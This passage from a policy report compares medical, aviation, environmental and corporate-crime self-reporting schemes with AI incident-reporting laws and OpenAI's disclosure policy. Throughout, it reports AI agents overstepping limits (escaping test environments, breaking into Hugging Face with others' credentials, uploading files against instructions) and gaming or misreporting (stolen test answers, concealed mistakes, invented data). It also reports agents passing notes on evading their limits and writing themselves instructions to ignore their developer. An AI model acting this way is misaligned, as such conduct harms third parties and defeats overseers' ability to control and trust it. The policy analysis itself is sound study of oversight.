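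Withholding safety data about a drug can be expensive even when the drug may not cause the suspected harm. The FDA restricted GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia in 2010 because of a suspected heart risk, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after concluding that the risk was not real. By then the company had paid $3 billion to settle charges over several drugs, including a charge that it had withheld safety data about Avandia, as Andrews recounts.

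### Fewer cases and no agreed definition

The 15-day reports alone would probably not have exposed Vioxx's heart risk. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so one more looks unremarkable, and it took trials with comparison groups to reveal the excess. Individual reports work best for rare and distinctive injuries. Even then, regulators need many patients taking the same drug, some idea of how many, and agreement about what counts as serious.

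AI regulators have little of this. The known losses of control are few and varied, and developers replace their models within months. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. Gailmard and colleagues warn that regulators can learn little about risk from a count of incidents unless they also know how much people use the system. California's figure of 80 has this problem, because 80 losses of control in 1,000 test runs would be far more worrying than 80 in ten million.

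But a regulator doesn't need a hundred cases to act on a report that a model has logged into a stranger's server. The developer can often tell from its records what the model did, whereas a doctor may never learn why a patient's liver failed. In the first days, the developer is more likely to be unsure how far the model got, and it can check that after reporting a suspicion.

The four facts could also be adapted. A loss of control might become reportable once anyone working for the developer knows roughly what happened, which model did it, whose system or data it affected, and which person or log recorded it. Under a 15-day rule, the reporting period for Irregular's clients would have begun when Irregular knew these facts, because it was their contractor. A regulator would then have received reports from all four developers by about mid-August, a month before Google's incidents became public.

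A rule limited to outside victims would not have covered OpenAI's alert of 27 June. If the rule had also covered internal systems, a report would have been due on 4 July under a seven-day deadline, or on 12 July under a 15-day deadline, when agents were already breaking into Hugging Face. Fifteen days is tolerable for a drug regulator looking for patterns over months, but too long for an intrusion that may still be going on.

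Medicine's distinction between expected and unexpected events could also help decide which of a developer's many episodes need immediate notice and which can wait for a periodic count. The nearest thing to a drug label is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known faults. But developers write their own system cards, whereas the FDA has to approve a drug's label, so a developer could list every conceivable fault in advance and then treat nothing as unexpected. The European rule avoids this problem by requiring fast reports of all serious reactions, even those listed on the label.

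Researchers who want an adverse-event system for AI mostly favour starting small. Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report a short list of severe events, invite voluntary reports of other events, and protect those who report promptly from punishment unless they were wilfully negligent. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, make similar recommendations and would let officials revise the list as reports come in. Their agreement is weaker support for this approach because Gailmard, Spence and another co-author worked on both proposals.

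A short list of reportable events makes reports easier to compare, but a list written in 2025 would probably not have included agents leaving each other notes on a German wiki. Bommasani and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen risks. Defining events by their effects, as medicine does, would help. The category "a model changed an outside website without permission" would have covered the wiki posts even if nobody had predicted them.

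Wei and Heim compared nine industries, including pharmaceuticals, and found that few reporting systems manage both to support learning and to hold companies responsible. Learning requires people to report freely, but a system meant to hold companies responsible may punish them for what they report. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems. The drug system comes fairly close to combining the two, because the FDA collects the reports and can also take a drug off the market. This may work because a company normally gets in trouble for hiding a reaction or selling a dangerous drug, not for sending a report.

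Drug regulation covers trials as well as drugs on sale, whereas Gailmard and colleagues and the California report both concentrate on harm after an AI model's release. Bommasani and colleagues even suggest that developers could earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This difference from drug regulation matters more since 2026, when models broke into Hugging Face and other organisations during testing. The rules for drug trials are therefore a better guide for AI than the rules for drugs on sale, because they apply before approval, set the shortest deadline for the gravest events, and require a warning to everyone else testing the same drug.

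## Immunity for those who report themselves: aviation, pollution and corporate crime

Cartel immunity depends on each member's fear that another will confess first, but a developer that loses control of a model usually has no partner who could confess. Under three American schemes, pilots who break a rule by mistake, factories that pollute and companies whose employees commit crimes can earn immunity or a smaller penalty by reporting themselves, however many others do the same. They must report in time, and the schemes treat late reports very differently.

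### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme after the investigation showed how little information the industry shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA.

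The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

For example, a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude describes what happened on a form and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's staff can use the strip to ask the pilot questions, then date-stamp it and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If the report reveals an urgent danger, they warn the FAA without giving names. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The FAA also says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

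If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, perhaps from an air traffic controller, the pilot can use the returned strip to prove that he or she reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it. Talbot Martin, a lawyer who advises AOPA's members, says the FAA formally added the second starting point in an earlier version of its guidance.

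The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

A pilot who reports on day 11 gets no protection, but the report does the pilot no harm, because NASA removes the name. In the earlier cost model, D is close to zero on every day, so silence never becomes the better choice. Pilots in the same cockpit don't compete to report first, though each needs to file a separate report. *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) describes captains who tried to file for their first officers too. NASA refused to let one report cover both pilots, and pointed out that several accounts of one incident give a fuller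 picture.

The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. The reports are better for discovering hazards than for measuring how common they are. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so a jump in reports about one kind of mistake could mean that pilots are making it more often, or only that the FAA has started punishing it. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can call the pilot to ask more questions.

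A similar system could suit near misses at AI developers, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. The OpenAI staff who saw agents passing notes in May could have reported it without waiting for their managers to understand it. But there are so few leading developers that a report detailed enough to be useful might identify the company even without naming it. When a pilot strays from the right altitude but lands safely, usually nobody else needs to act. Victims of an AI incident may need to change their passwords, so NASA's method could not replace notifying them.

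### The part of a fine that polluters still pay

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered smaller penalties under its Audit Policy to firms that report their own violations. To qualify, a firm has to find the violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it quickly and prevent it from recurring, according to an EPA summary (2021). The policy has nine conditions in all, which also exclude repeat offenders and violations that cause serious harm.

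The EPA divides a penalty into the economic benefit, which is what the firm gained by breaking the rules, and the gravity-based penalty, which is an added amount for the seriousness of the violation. It waives all of the gravity-based penalty for a firm that meets every condition, but can still collect the economic benefit. A firm that found the violation by chance, rather than through an audit or a similar system, gets 75 per cent off the gravity-based penalty. The EPA also won't recommend prosecuting a firm that discloses a crime and meets the conditions.

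Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by running without a legally required filter, and the gravity-based penalty would be $500,000 (both figures are invented). If inspectors find out, the factory pays $700,000. If the factory discloses the problem on time, it pays $200,000 if it found the problem in an audit, or $325,000 if it found it by luck.

Collecting the $200,000 removes the factory's advantage over a competitor that bought the filter. A regulator could likewise charge a developer what it saved by not isolating its tests properly. But the charge makes disclosure less attractive. If the factory thinks its chance of being caught is below 200/700, or about 29 per cent, it expects to pay less by staying silent, even before counting the cost of fitting the filter.

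The firm has 21 days to disclose. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, the 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there is a violation. Delaying a briefing to managers, which is what went wrong at Twitter, therefore doesn't gain a company any time.

The deadline was originally 10 days. Of the first 274 disclosures, 53 arrived late, and about half of those met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. So roughly one in ten firms that came forward lost its right to the discount only because it reported late. The EPA extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000. Some firms evidently report even after missing a deadline, but the figures don't include those that missed it and decided to say nothing.

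The EPA is more lenient with new owners. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) explains that a company which buys a polluting site and reports problems dating from before the purchase may not have to pay even the amount the previous owner gained by delaying spending. Like Uber's new chief executive, these buyers can reveal a secret they inherited, as long as the authorities do not impose the full penalty on them.

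### Whether firms confess without inspectors

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled comprehensive data on disclosures under the Audit Policy to find out what made firms use it. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they were offered immunity from prosecution.

Research published two years earlier, however, had found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased companies' use of the policy. But in hazardous waste, the facilities that inspectors visited most often were more likely to disclose. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a theoretical economic analysis of the policy, concludes that self-reporting reduces the need for inspections but cannot remove it, because a firm that faces no inspections has little to fear from staying silent.

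Hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed violations also received fewer inspections afterwards. A manager could therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away from a serious one. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators did shift their attention away from firms that had disclosed, but that those firms went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. On average, then, the firms seem to have deserved the lighter treatment, though some may have disclosed only to avoid inspections.

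Short and Toffel also tracked which industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Sites were more likely to do so if they were closely watched by regulators or had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had bad records. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, law professor James Salzman says plenty of data link big penalties to better compliance, but the article itself credits regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" when firms keep their promises.

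This weakens the case for using immunity as a substitute for supervising AI developers. A factory's smoke is visible from the road, and an inspector can sample its waste water. But an AI developer often holds the only records of what its model did, and no inspector routinely reads them. Without some outside check, a developer may still be better off staying silent, even if reporting would bring full immunity from a fine.

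### Companies that report their own crimes

In 2016 the US Justice Department began to formalise its treatment of companies that confess to foreign bribery, and it has since made the terms steadily more generous. In March 2026 it adopted a single policy for all corporate crimes except cartels, which it announced in *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that a memo in October told prosecutors in the department's new Fraud Division to follow the policy.

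| What the company does | What it can usually expect |
|---|---|
| Reports promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem | No prosecution, but it gives up its profits from the crime |
| Does the same, but its report comes too late | A non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the normal range |
| Reports within 120 days of an employee's internal complaint, even if the employee told the department first | No prosecution, if it meets the other conditions |
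| Says nothing, then cooperates when caught | Prosecutors decide, and may still reduce the fine |

Under a non-prosecution agreement, the company pays and accepts certain obligations, and the department brings no charges as long as the company meets them. The department calls the case in the second row a "near miss", meaning a report that narrowly fails to qualify, not a narrowly avoided accident. A company can get a worse outcome than the table shows if senior managers took part, the crime was very profitable or widespread, or the company has offended before.

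The department first applied the near-miss terms in October 2026, to Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment. Between 2018 and 2022 the company's Russian subsidiary had filled 11 orders destined for a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missiles. The company investigated after a whistleblower complained in April 2022, and reopened the inquiry some months later when more allegations arrived. That October a journalist gave the company further information, and it told the department a few days before the article appeared.

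That was too late to avoid a penalty, because the company reported in anticipation of press coverage. The department still gave it credit for investigating in good faith before the journalist called. Extreme Networks paid a fine of about $488,000 and forfeited the same amount again, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). An earlier report would probably have saved it the fine and the three-year agreement, but not the forfeiture. It also paid the Treasury about $1.5 million over the same sales, so more than half of what it paid went to an authority that the Justice Department's leniency did not bind.

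A few months before, the German company Bosch had disclosed its own export violations while it was still investigating them, and the department declined to prosecute. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, as Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported. That was far more than the company that disclosed late paid, but the two cases involved different conduct, so a developer can't compare the totals to learn how much delay adds to what a company pays.

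Nobody can say exactly how soon a company must report misconduct to get credit for a timely report. Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure*, examined nearly two dozen cases from the past decade. In nine of them the company got that credit, but the documents gave a measurable period in only two. One company reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct, and the other within two weeks of its board hearing about it. An official suggested in 2023 that companies had generally been in time if they reported within six months, according to Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *The Disclosure Calculus*.

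Albemarle, a chemicals company, took longer to report bribery to the department. According to JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never*, it reported about nine months after obtaining evidence and 16 months after first discovering the problem. The report was late by either measure, but the company still got 45 per cent off its fine because it cooperated and made thorough changes, including dismissing 11 employees.

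The 120-day rule for complaints by employees is much clearer. The department started paying some whistleblowers in 2024, which gave employees a reason to go to it directly. Under its earlier policy, a company's report did not count as voluntary if the company made it because an employee was threatening to report. Now such a report can count as voluntary, provided that the company makes it as soon as reasonably practicable, even if its own investigation is unfinished, as the National Law Review explains. The date of an internal complaint is also easy to prove. But the rule helps only companies whose employees complain internally, so it rewards companies for having a reporting channel that staff trust.

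A report does not normally count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it, and this condition would matter a good deal to AI developers. McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* lists such a duty among the reasons a disclosure may be a "near miss" that does not fully qualify. A law that makes reporting compulsory can therefore reduce the reward for reporting.

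The other is how authorities treat a second secret that a company reveals while under investigation for the first. When Walmart was under investigation over Mexico, it disclosed misconduct in Brazil, China and India that the government had not discovered. Gaskin reports that it got no credit for voluntary disclosure, because the Mexican investigation had already begun. The Antitrust Division's Amnesty Plus, by contrast, gives a company extra leniency for revealing another cartel. OpenAI made its choice about the wiki posts while officials were asking about Hugging Face, so its position looked much more like Walmart's.

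### A cliff or a slope

Under the FAA's and the EPA's rules, someone who reports one day late loses every promised benefit. The Justice Department has moved towards a sliding scale, on which a late report earns less than a prompt one but more than nothing. Each approach has a drawback, as another invented example shows.

Suppose a company has made 20 from a crime that carries a full fine of 100. If it reports on time, it gives up only the 20. If it is caught, it gives up the 20 and pays the fine, for a total of 120. There is a 30 per cent chance that a journalist or an investigator will start asking questions, and the company expects to hear about the questions soon enough to report first.

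| | Cliff | Slope, 50% off the fine | Slope, 75% off the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on time | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reporting late | 120 | 70 | 45 |
| Average cost of waiting until someone asks | 36 | 21 | 13.5 |
| Chance of being caught above which a late report beats silence | 100% | 58% | 38% |

Under a cliff, the company should report at once, since waiting costs 36 on average. But once it is late, it gains nothing by coming forward unless it is certain to be caught. The 75 per cent discount gives a late company a much stronger reason to confess, but it also encourages companies to wait, because waiting then costs 13.5 and reporting at once costs 20. With a 50 per cent discount, waiting is only slightly worse than reporting at once. In 2025 the department offered near-miss companies a flat 75 per cent, and in 2026 it changed this to a range of 50 to 75 per cent, which at least lets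 prosecutors offer less to a company that waited on purpose.

The danger comes from companies that wait for a journalist's call, so one solution is to make the discount depend on what prompted the report. A company that came forward late but unprompted could get 75 per cent off, and one that reported only after someone else had started asking could get nothing. In the example, waiting would then cost 36, as under the cliff, but a late company could still gain by confessing if it thought its chance of being caught was above 38 per cent. This agrees with Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a confession loses value as the authorities get closer to the answer.

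The Justice Department's practice fits this only in part. It denies full credit to companies if the press or a whistleblower discloses the problem first, but it also gave Albemarle less credit because of the time it took to report. And it was fairly lenient with Extreme Networks, which a journalist had already contacted. That may have been fair, since the company had been investigating for months, but other companies will notice how little the delay hurt it.

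A strict deadline for leniency does less damage in aviation because a late report doesn't harm the pilot. A polluter has to identify itself when it reports, so once it has missed the deadline for a reduced penalty, it can have a reason never to report. Most AI incidents would be more like the polluter's case.

### Does immunity excuse carelessness?

The waiver for pilots excuses some carelessness, since most inadvertent violations are careless. The FAA justifies this by arguing that a pilot who reports a mistake has a constructive attitude and is less likely to repeat it. To limit the damage, the agency keeps the finding of violation on record and excludes any pilot with another finding in the past five years. No one has run the comparison that would settle the matter, between pilots offered the waiver and pilots not offered it. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training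 and instruments have also improved, so the waiver's contribution is unclear.

The evidence on polluters is better. Toffel and Short found that firms improved after using the Audit Policy, whereas they should have got worse if immunity had made them careless. However, the firms chose to take part, and a manager who voluntarily reports a violation may have been about to make improvements anyway.

In corporate crime, the threat of prosecuting individuals provides some of the deterrence that fines would otherwise provide. The Justice Department announced that it had declined to prosecute Balt, a French maker of medical devices, over bribes to a doctor at a public hospital. The company gave up about $1.2 million, and a grand jury indicted one of its former executives and a consultant. The 1993 cartel policy protects employees who confess along with their company, but the policy applied to Balt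 does not. Leaving employees open to prosecution should discourage wrongdoing, but it can also delay disclosure if those employees help decide whether the company reports.

The complaint about trivial reports has more support. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing reports than emissions. Firms may have disclosed minor violations because they wanted the reduced penalties and faced little embarrassment, while keeping quiet about serious pollution. That would resemble the earlier disclosure models, in which managers reveal moderately bad news and withhold the worst.

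Large companies face a similar choice over crime. Andrews and colleagues, who advise them, say that some decide not to report because the Justice Department may never find out, and because cooperating could still reduce their penalty meaningfully if it did. Disclosure also brings legal fees, publicity and possibly lawsuits from others. In October the government extended leniency for self-reporting to health-care companies that break the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding public programmes. Those that report themselves may pay less than half the usual penalties, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026).

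A trivial report can still be useful. United's narrow escape in 1974 hurt nobody, and on its own it might have looked like one crew's misreading of a chart. NASA can collect such reports because its staff screen them and nobody has to decide on a penalty for each. The EPA and the Justice Department, however, have to negotiate with every firm that applies, so many minor confessions would take staff away from the serious cases.

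Immunity for AI developers would also need to distinguish accidents from choices, and the events at OpenAI that summer show how hard that is. Staff chose to continue a hacking test after the alert of 27 June, but they did not intend their agents to break into another company. The FAA's exclusion of deliberate acts might not cover that decision, because nobody meant to break a rule. An exclusion for repeated violations would work better, but only if someone had reported the first violation.

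## What AI law and company policy require today

In July 2026, California was the only US state with a law in force requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. New York and Illinois will enforce similar laws from 1 January 2027, with much shorter deadlines but the same definition of a reportable incident. A developer in OpenAI's position next year could therefore be subject to a 72-hour reporting deadline but still not be required to report the breach.

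### Four sets of rules

| Rule | What starts the clock | Normal deadline | Who must be told | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Deciding that one has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | A state office | $1 million for a first violation |
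| Illinois (SB 315) | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

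The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A small model such as the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police may fall below that threshold, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined under SB 53, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

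New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, covering a narrower range of developers and lowering the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The new maximum for a first violation comes from The Paypers, a trade publication, and the Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as largely harmonised and argues that together they set a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

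The state laws differ in what starts the reporting deadline. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident when it notices the event or when it concludes that the event qualifies, so a developer can investigate for six weeks and argue that its 15 days have only just begun. New York's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* Act closes most of that gap. Its 72 hours also start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if no one has formally decided so. The American cyber-incident law uses much the same test.

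A developer in California must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has the same rule. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the state's law also requires protections for whistleblowers.

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim or the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

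A developer gains almost nothing under California's SB 53 by reporting early. The law does not offer a smaller penalty for reporting promptly, and it does not stop the attorney general from using the report in a lawsuit. Illinois requires developers to send the report directly to its attorney general, the only official who can sue under that law. Pilots, by contrast, send their reports to NASA because it cannot punish them.

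A developer may also lose little by staying silent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The European maximum is much higher. A company with a worldwide annual turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover.

### The breach under the state test

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state laws to the Hugging Face breach within days of OpenAI's announcement. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of four events:

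1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

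A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred, and nobody was hurt in the breach. The law explicitly covers loss of control, but only if it kills or injures someone, which none of the 2026 incidents described so far is known to have done.

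The fourth category requires deception, and Arnold and Llerena think the case could go either way on that point. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may just have used every means available to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's lawyers could also have pointed out that the deception must be "against the frontier developer". Breaking out through a software flaw is closer to forcing a lock than to telling a lie, and an agent that logs in with somebody else's password deceives the system's owner, which was Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception, especially the notes in which agents told each other how to get around their limits.

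The requirement about the setting is easier to satisfy. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but it wanted the hacking to stay inside a closed environment. It had not designed the test to find out whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic-risk requirement the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One could reply that an agent able to break into one company without human help might do the same to a hospital or a power grid, and that the law should capture this kind of warning. But the law requires a material increase in risk without defining a baseline. A developer that had already publicly described its model as a dangerous hacker could argue that the breach only confirmed that description.

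Because all three requirements must be met, modest doubts about each can make it unlikely that the developer had to report. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer puts the chance that a court would find deception at 60 per cent, that it would accept the setting at 80 per cent, and that it would find the increase in risk at 30 per cent. If the three questions are independent, the chance that the developer had to report is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the state learns of the incident, a developer that keeps quiet faces an average fine of about $43,000, even if every fine is the maximum. In the earlier cost model, disclosing on the first day cost $10 million.

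OpenAI could therefore have defended not reporting the Hugging Face breach to the state, and the state's own reading of the law suggests that this defense would have succeeded. Google could have made a similar argument about Gemini's three intrusions, since it reported that nobody was harmed and that the model stopped by itself. The length of the deadline made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI published its statement one day after linking the breach to its models, which would have met even a 72-hour limit.

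SB 53 restricts what a developer that has not disclosed a loss of control can say. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that framework or about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule carries the same maximum fine as failing to report. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that excuse is harder to claim once the company knows its agents have escaped.

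### Needing the facts before the report

Under the state test, a developer must determine whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk of catastrophe has grown, before it knows whether it has to report. Investigations often answer these questions last, if at all. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require a developer to have it first.

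The reporting form makes the problem worse. SB 53 requires it to include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons the incident qualifies as critical. To file on time, a company has to argue that its model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely, probably while its lawyers are preparing for lawsuits. A drug company can report a patient's illness while denying that the drug caused it, but SB 53 has no similar rule.

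OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with SB 53 and the European code, follows the same order. Staff assess a possible incident, investigate it and analyse whether the law requires a report. If it does, they gather information from the investigation and send the report within the legal deadline. This is a natural way to comply, but the state never sees the cases that the company decides are not reportable, so it cannot tell whether those decisions are correct. SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports, and Hugging Face could have filed one, but a victim that is unaware of an incident cannot report it.

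A report can also satisfy SB 53 while containing very little. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know about the breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the problem, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how soon it told the victim. OpenAI voluntarily answered some of these questions in August, and officials then used its answers against it. As Arnold and Llerena had warned in July, voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

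Arnold and Llerena would make incidents reportable if they are unexpected, show advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or reveal a failure of safety or security. Any incident involving loss of control or deception would qualify, but others could too. Developers would have to send far more reports under this rule, which is a serious objection when developers are already investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Arnold and Llerena would keep the first notice short and collect many of the details in periodic reports. They would also allow more time to report some events like the Hugging Face breach. That might suit officials who want to learn from incidents, but only if a separate rule requires the developer to warn the victim immediately.

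### The European code and the wiki

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

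The code covers a case like the Hugging Face attack better than the state laws do, because a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody is injured and no model has deceived anyone. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack with its models, the report would have been due on 25 July.

The wiki posts are harder to classify under the European code. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the code, but accepted that the code did not settle the matter. Anyone could edit the site, so the agents did not have to break in, and cleaning up after them was a nuisance for the moderator rather than serious harm to property. The code's categories do not cover misalignment that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm.

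OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission anyway. It may have interpreted the categories broadly, or decided that it was safer to file an unnecessary report than to miss a required one. Either way, the filing shows that a developer can report a doubtful case to a regulator before deciding how to classify it.

### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September, 12 days after the wiki story. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

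| Track | When OpenAI tells the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed limit |

The company may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, though it may delay the details for legal or security reasons. It says it will favour openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. This improves on the state laws because an incident doesn't have to threaten a catastrophe before the public hears about it.

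The slow track is the weak point because cases involving a third party are the most likely to have no deadline, even though somebody outside OpenAI may need to act on them. It is reasonable to take longer over a public account, since the details might expose a victim's weaknesses. But the wiki belonged to a third party, and working out what thousands of agents had done there was complicated, so OpenAI could have put the wiki posts on the slow track and kept them from the public for just as long as it did.

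Other incidents suggest that a deadline is workable in such cases. OpenAI took one business day to announce its part in the Hugging Face breach and four to disclose the attack it heard about from Irregular. Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions found in its July search four business days after identifying them. All of these incidents involved third parties, and all of the disclosures would have met the six-day limit.

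The policy gives employees the right to appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled when they want to disclose an incident. That helps when a middle manager is blocking disclosure. If Reuters' sources are right, an appeal in the wiki case might have gone to the people who had already decided not to disclose the incident.

OpenAI published six incidents with the policy. In one, a model uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026. Those uploads were about 11 and eight months old by the time the public heard of them. In the other five:

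- An unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, in 27 of the summaries it used to keep track of its work.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Agents used an internal software store as a message board.
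- Agents that had instructions to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

Fried and Sabin do not date these five. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour it had observed "in the last six months", which does not fit an upload in October. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI first noticed the October upload in March or later. In that case, at least four months passed before anyone at the company knew, and the policy's deadlines could have shortened only the delay after that. If someone noticed it in October, OpenAI kept it from the public for most of a year.

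Several of these incidents are closer to what the state laws call deception than the Hugging Face breach was. A model that conceals its mistakes during training is deceiving its developer without being in a test designed to elicit deception. But these laws probably don't cover the incidents, because invented earnings figures don't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

### What other developers have promised

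Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. SB 53 does require every large developer to publish its own framework explaining, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But that requirement doesn't cover the much larger number of incidents that are not critical.

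Their European commitments differ too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", which leaves Meta more room to argue that a report was on time than a five-day limit would.

The companies' actions are a better guide than their promises. Anthropic took nine business days to publicly disclose the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police, which would have missed OpenAI's six-day limit but met the 12-day one. Google took about seven weeks to confirm Gemini's intrusions, and did so only after a newspaper had the story. A public deadline would have let outsiders see that Google was late, though it would not have forced the company to investigate faster.

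### Employees who know

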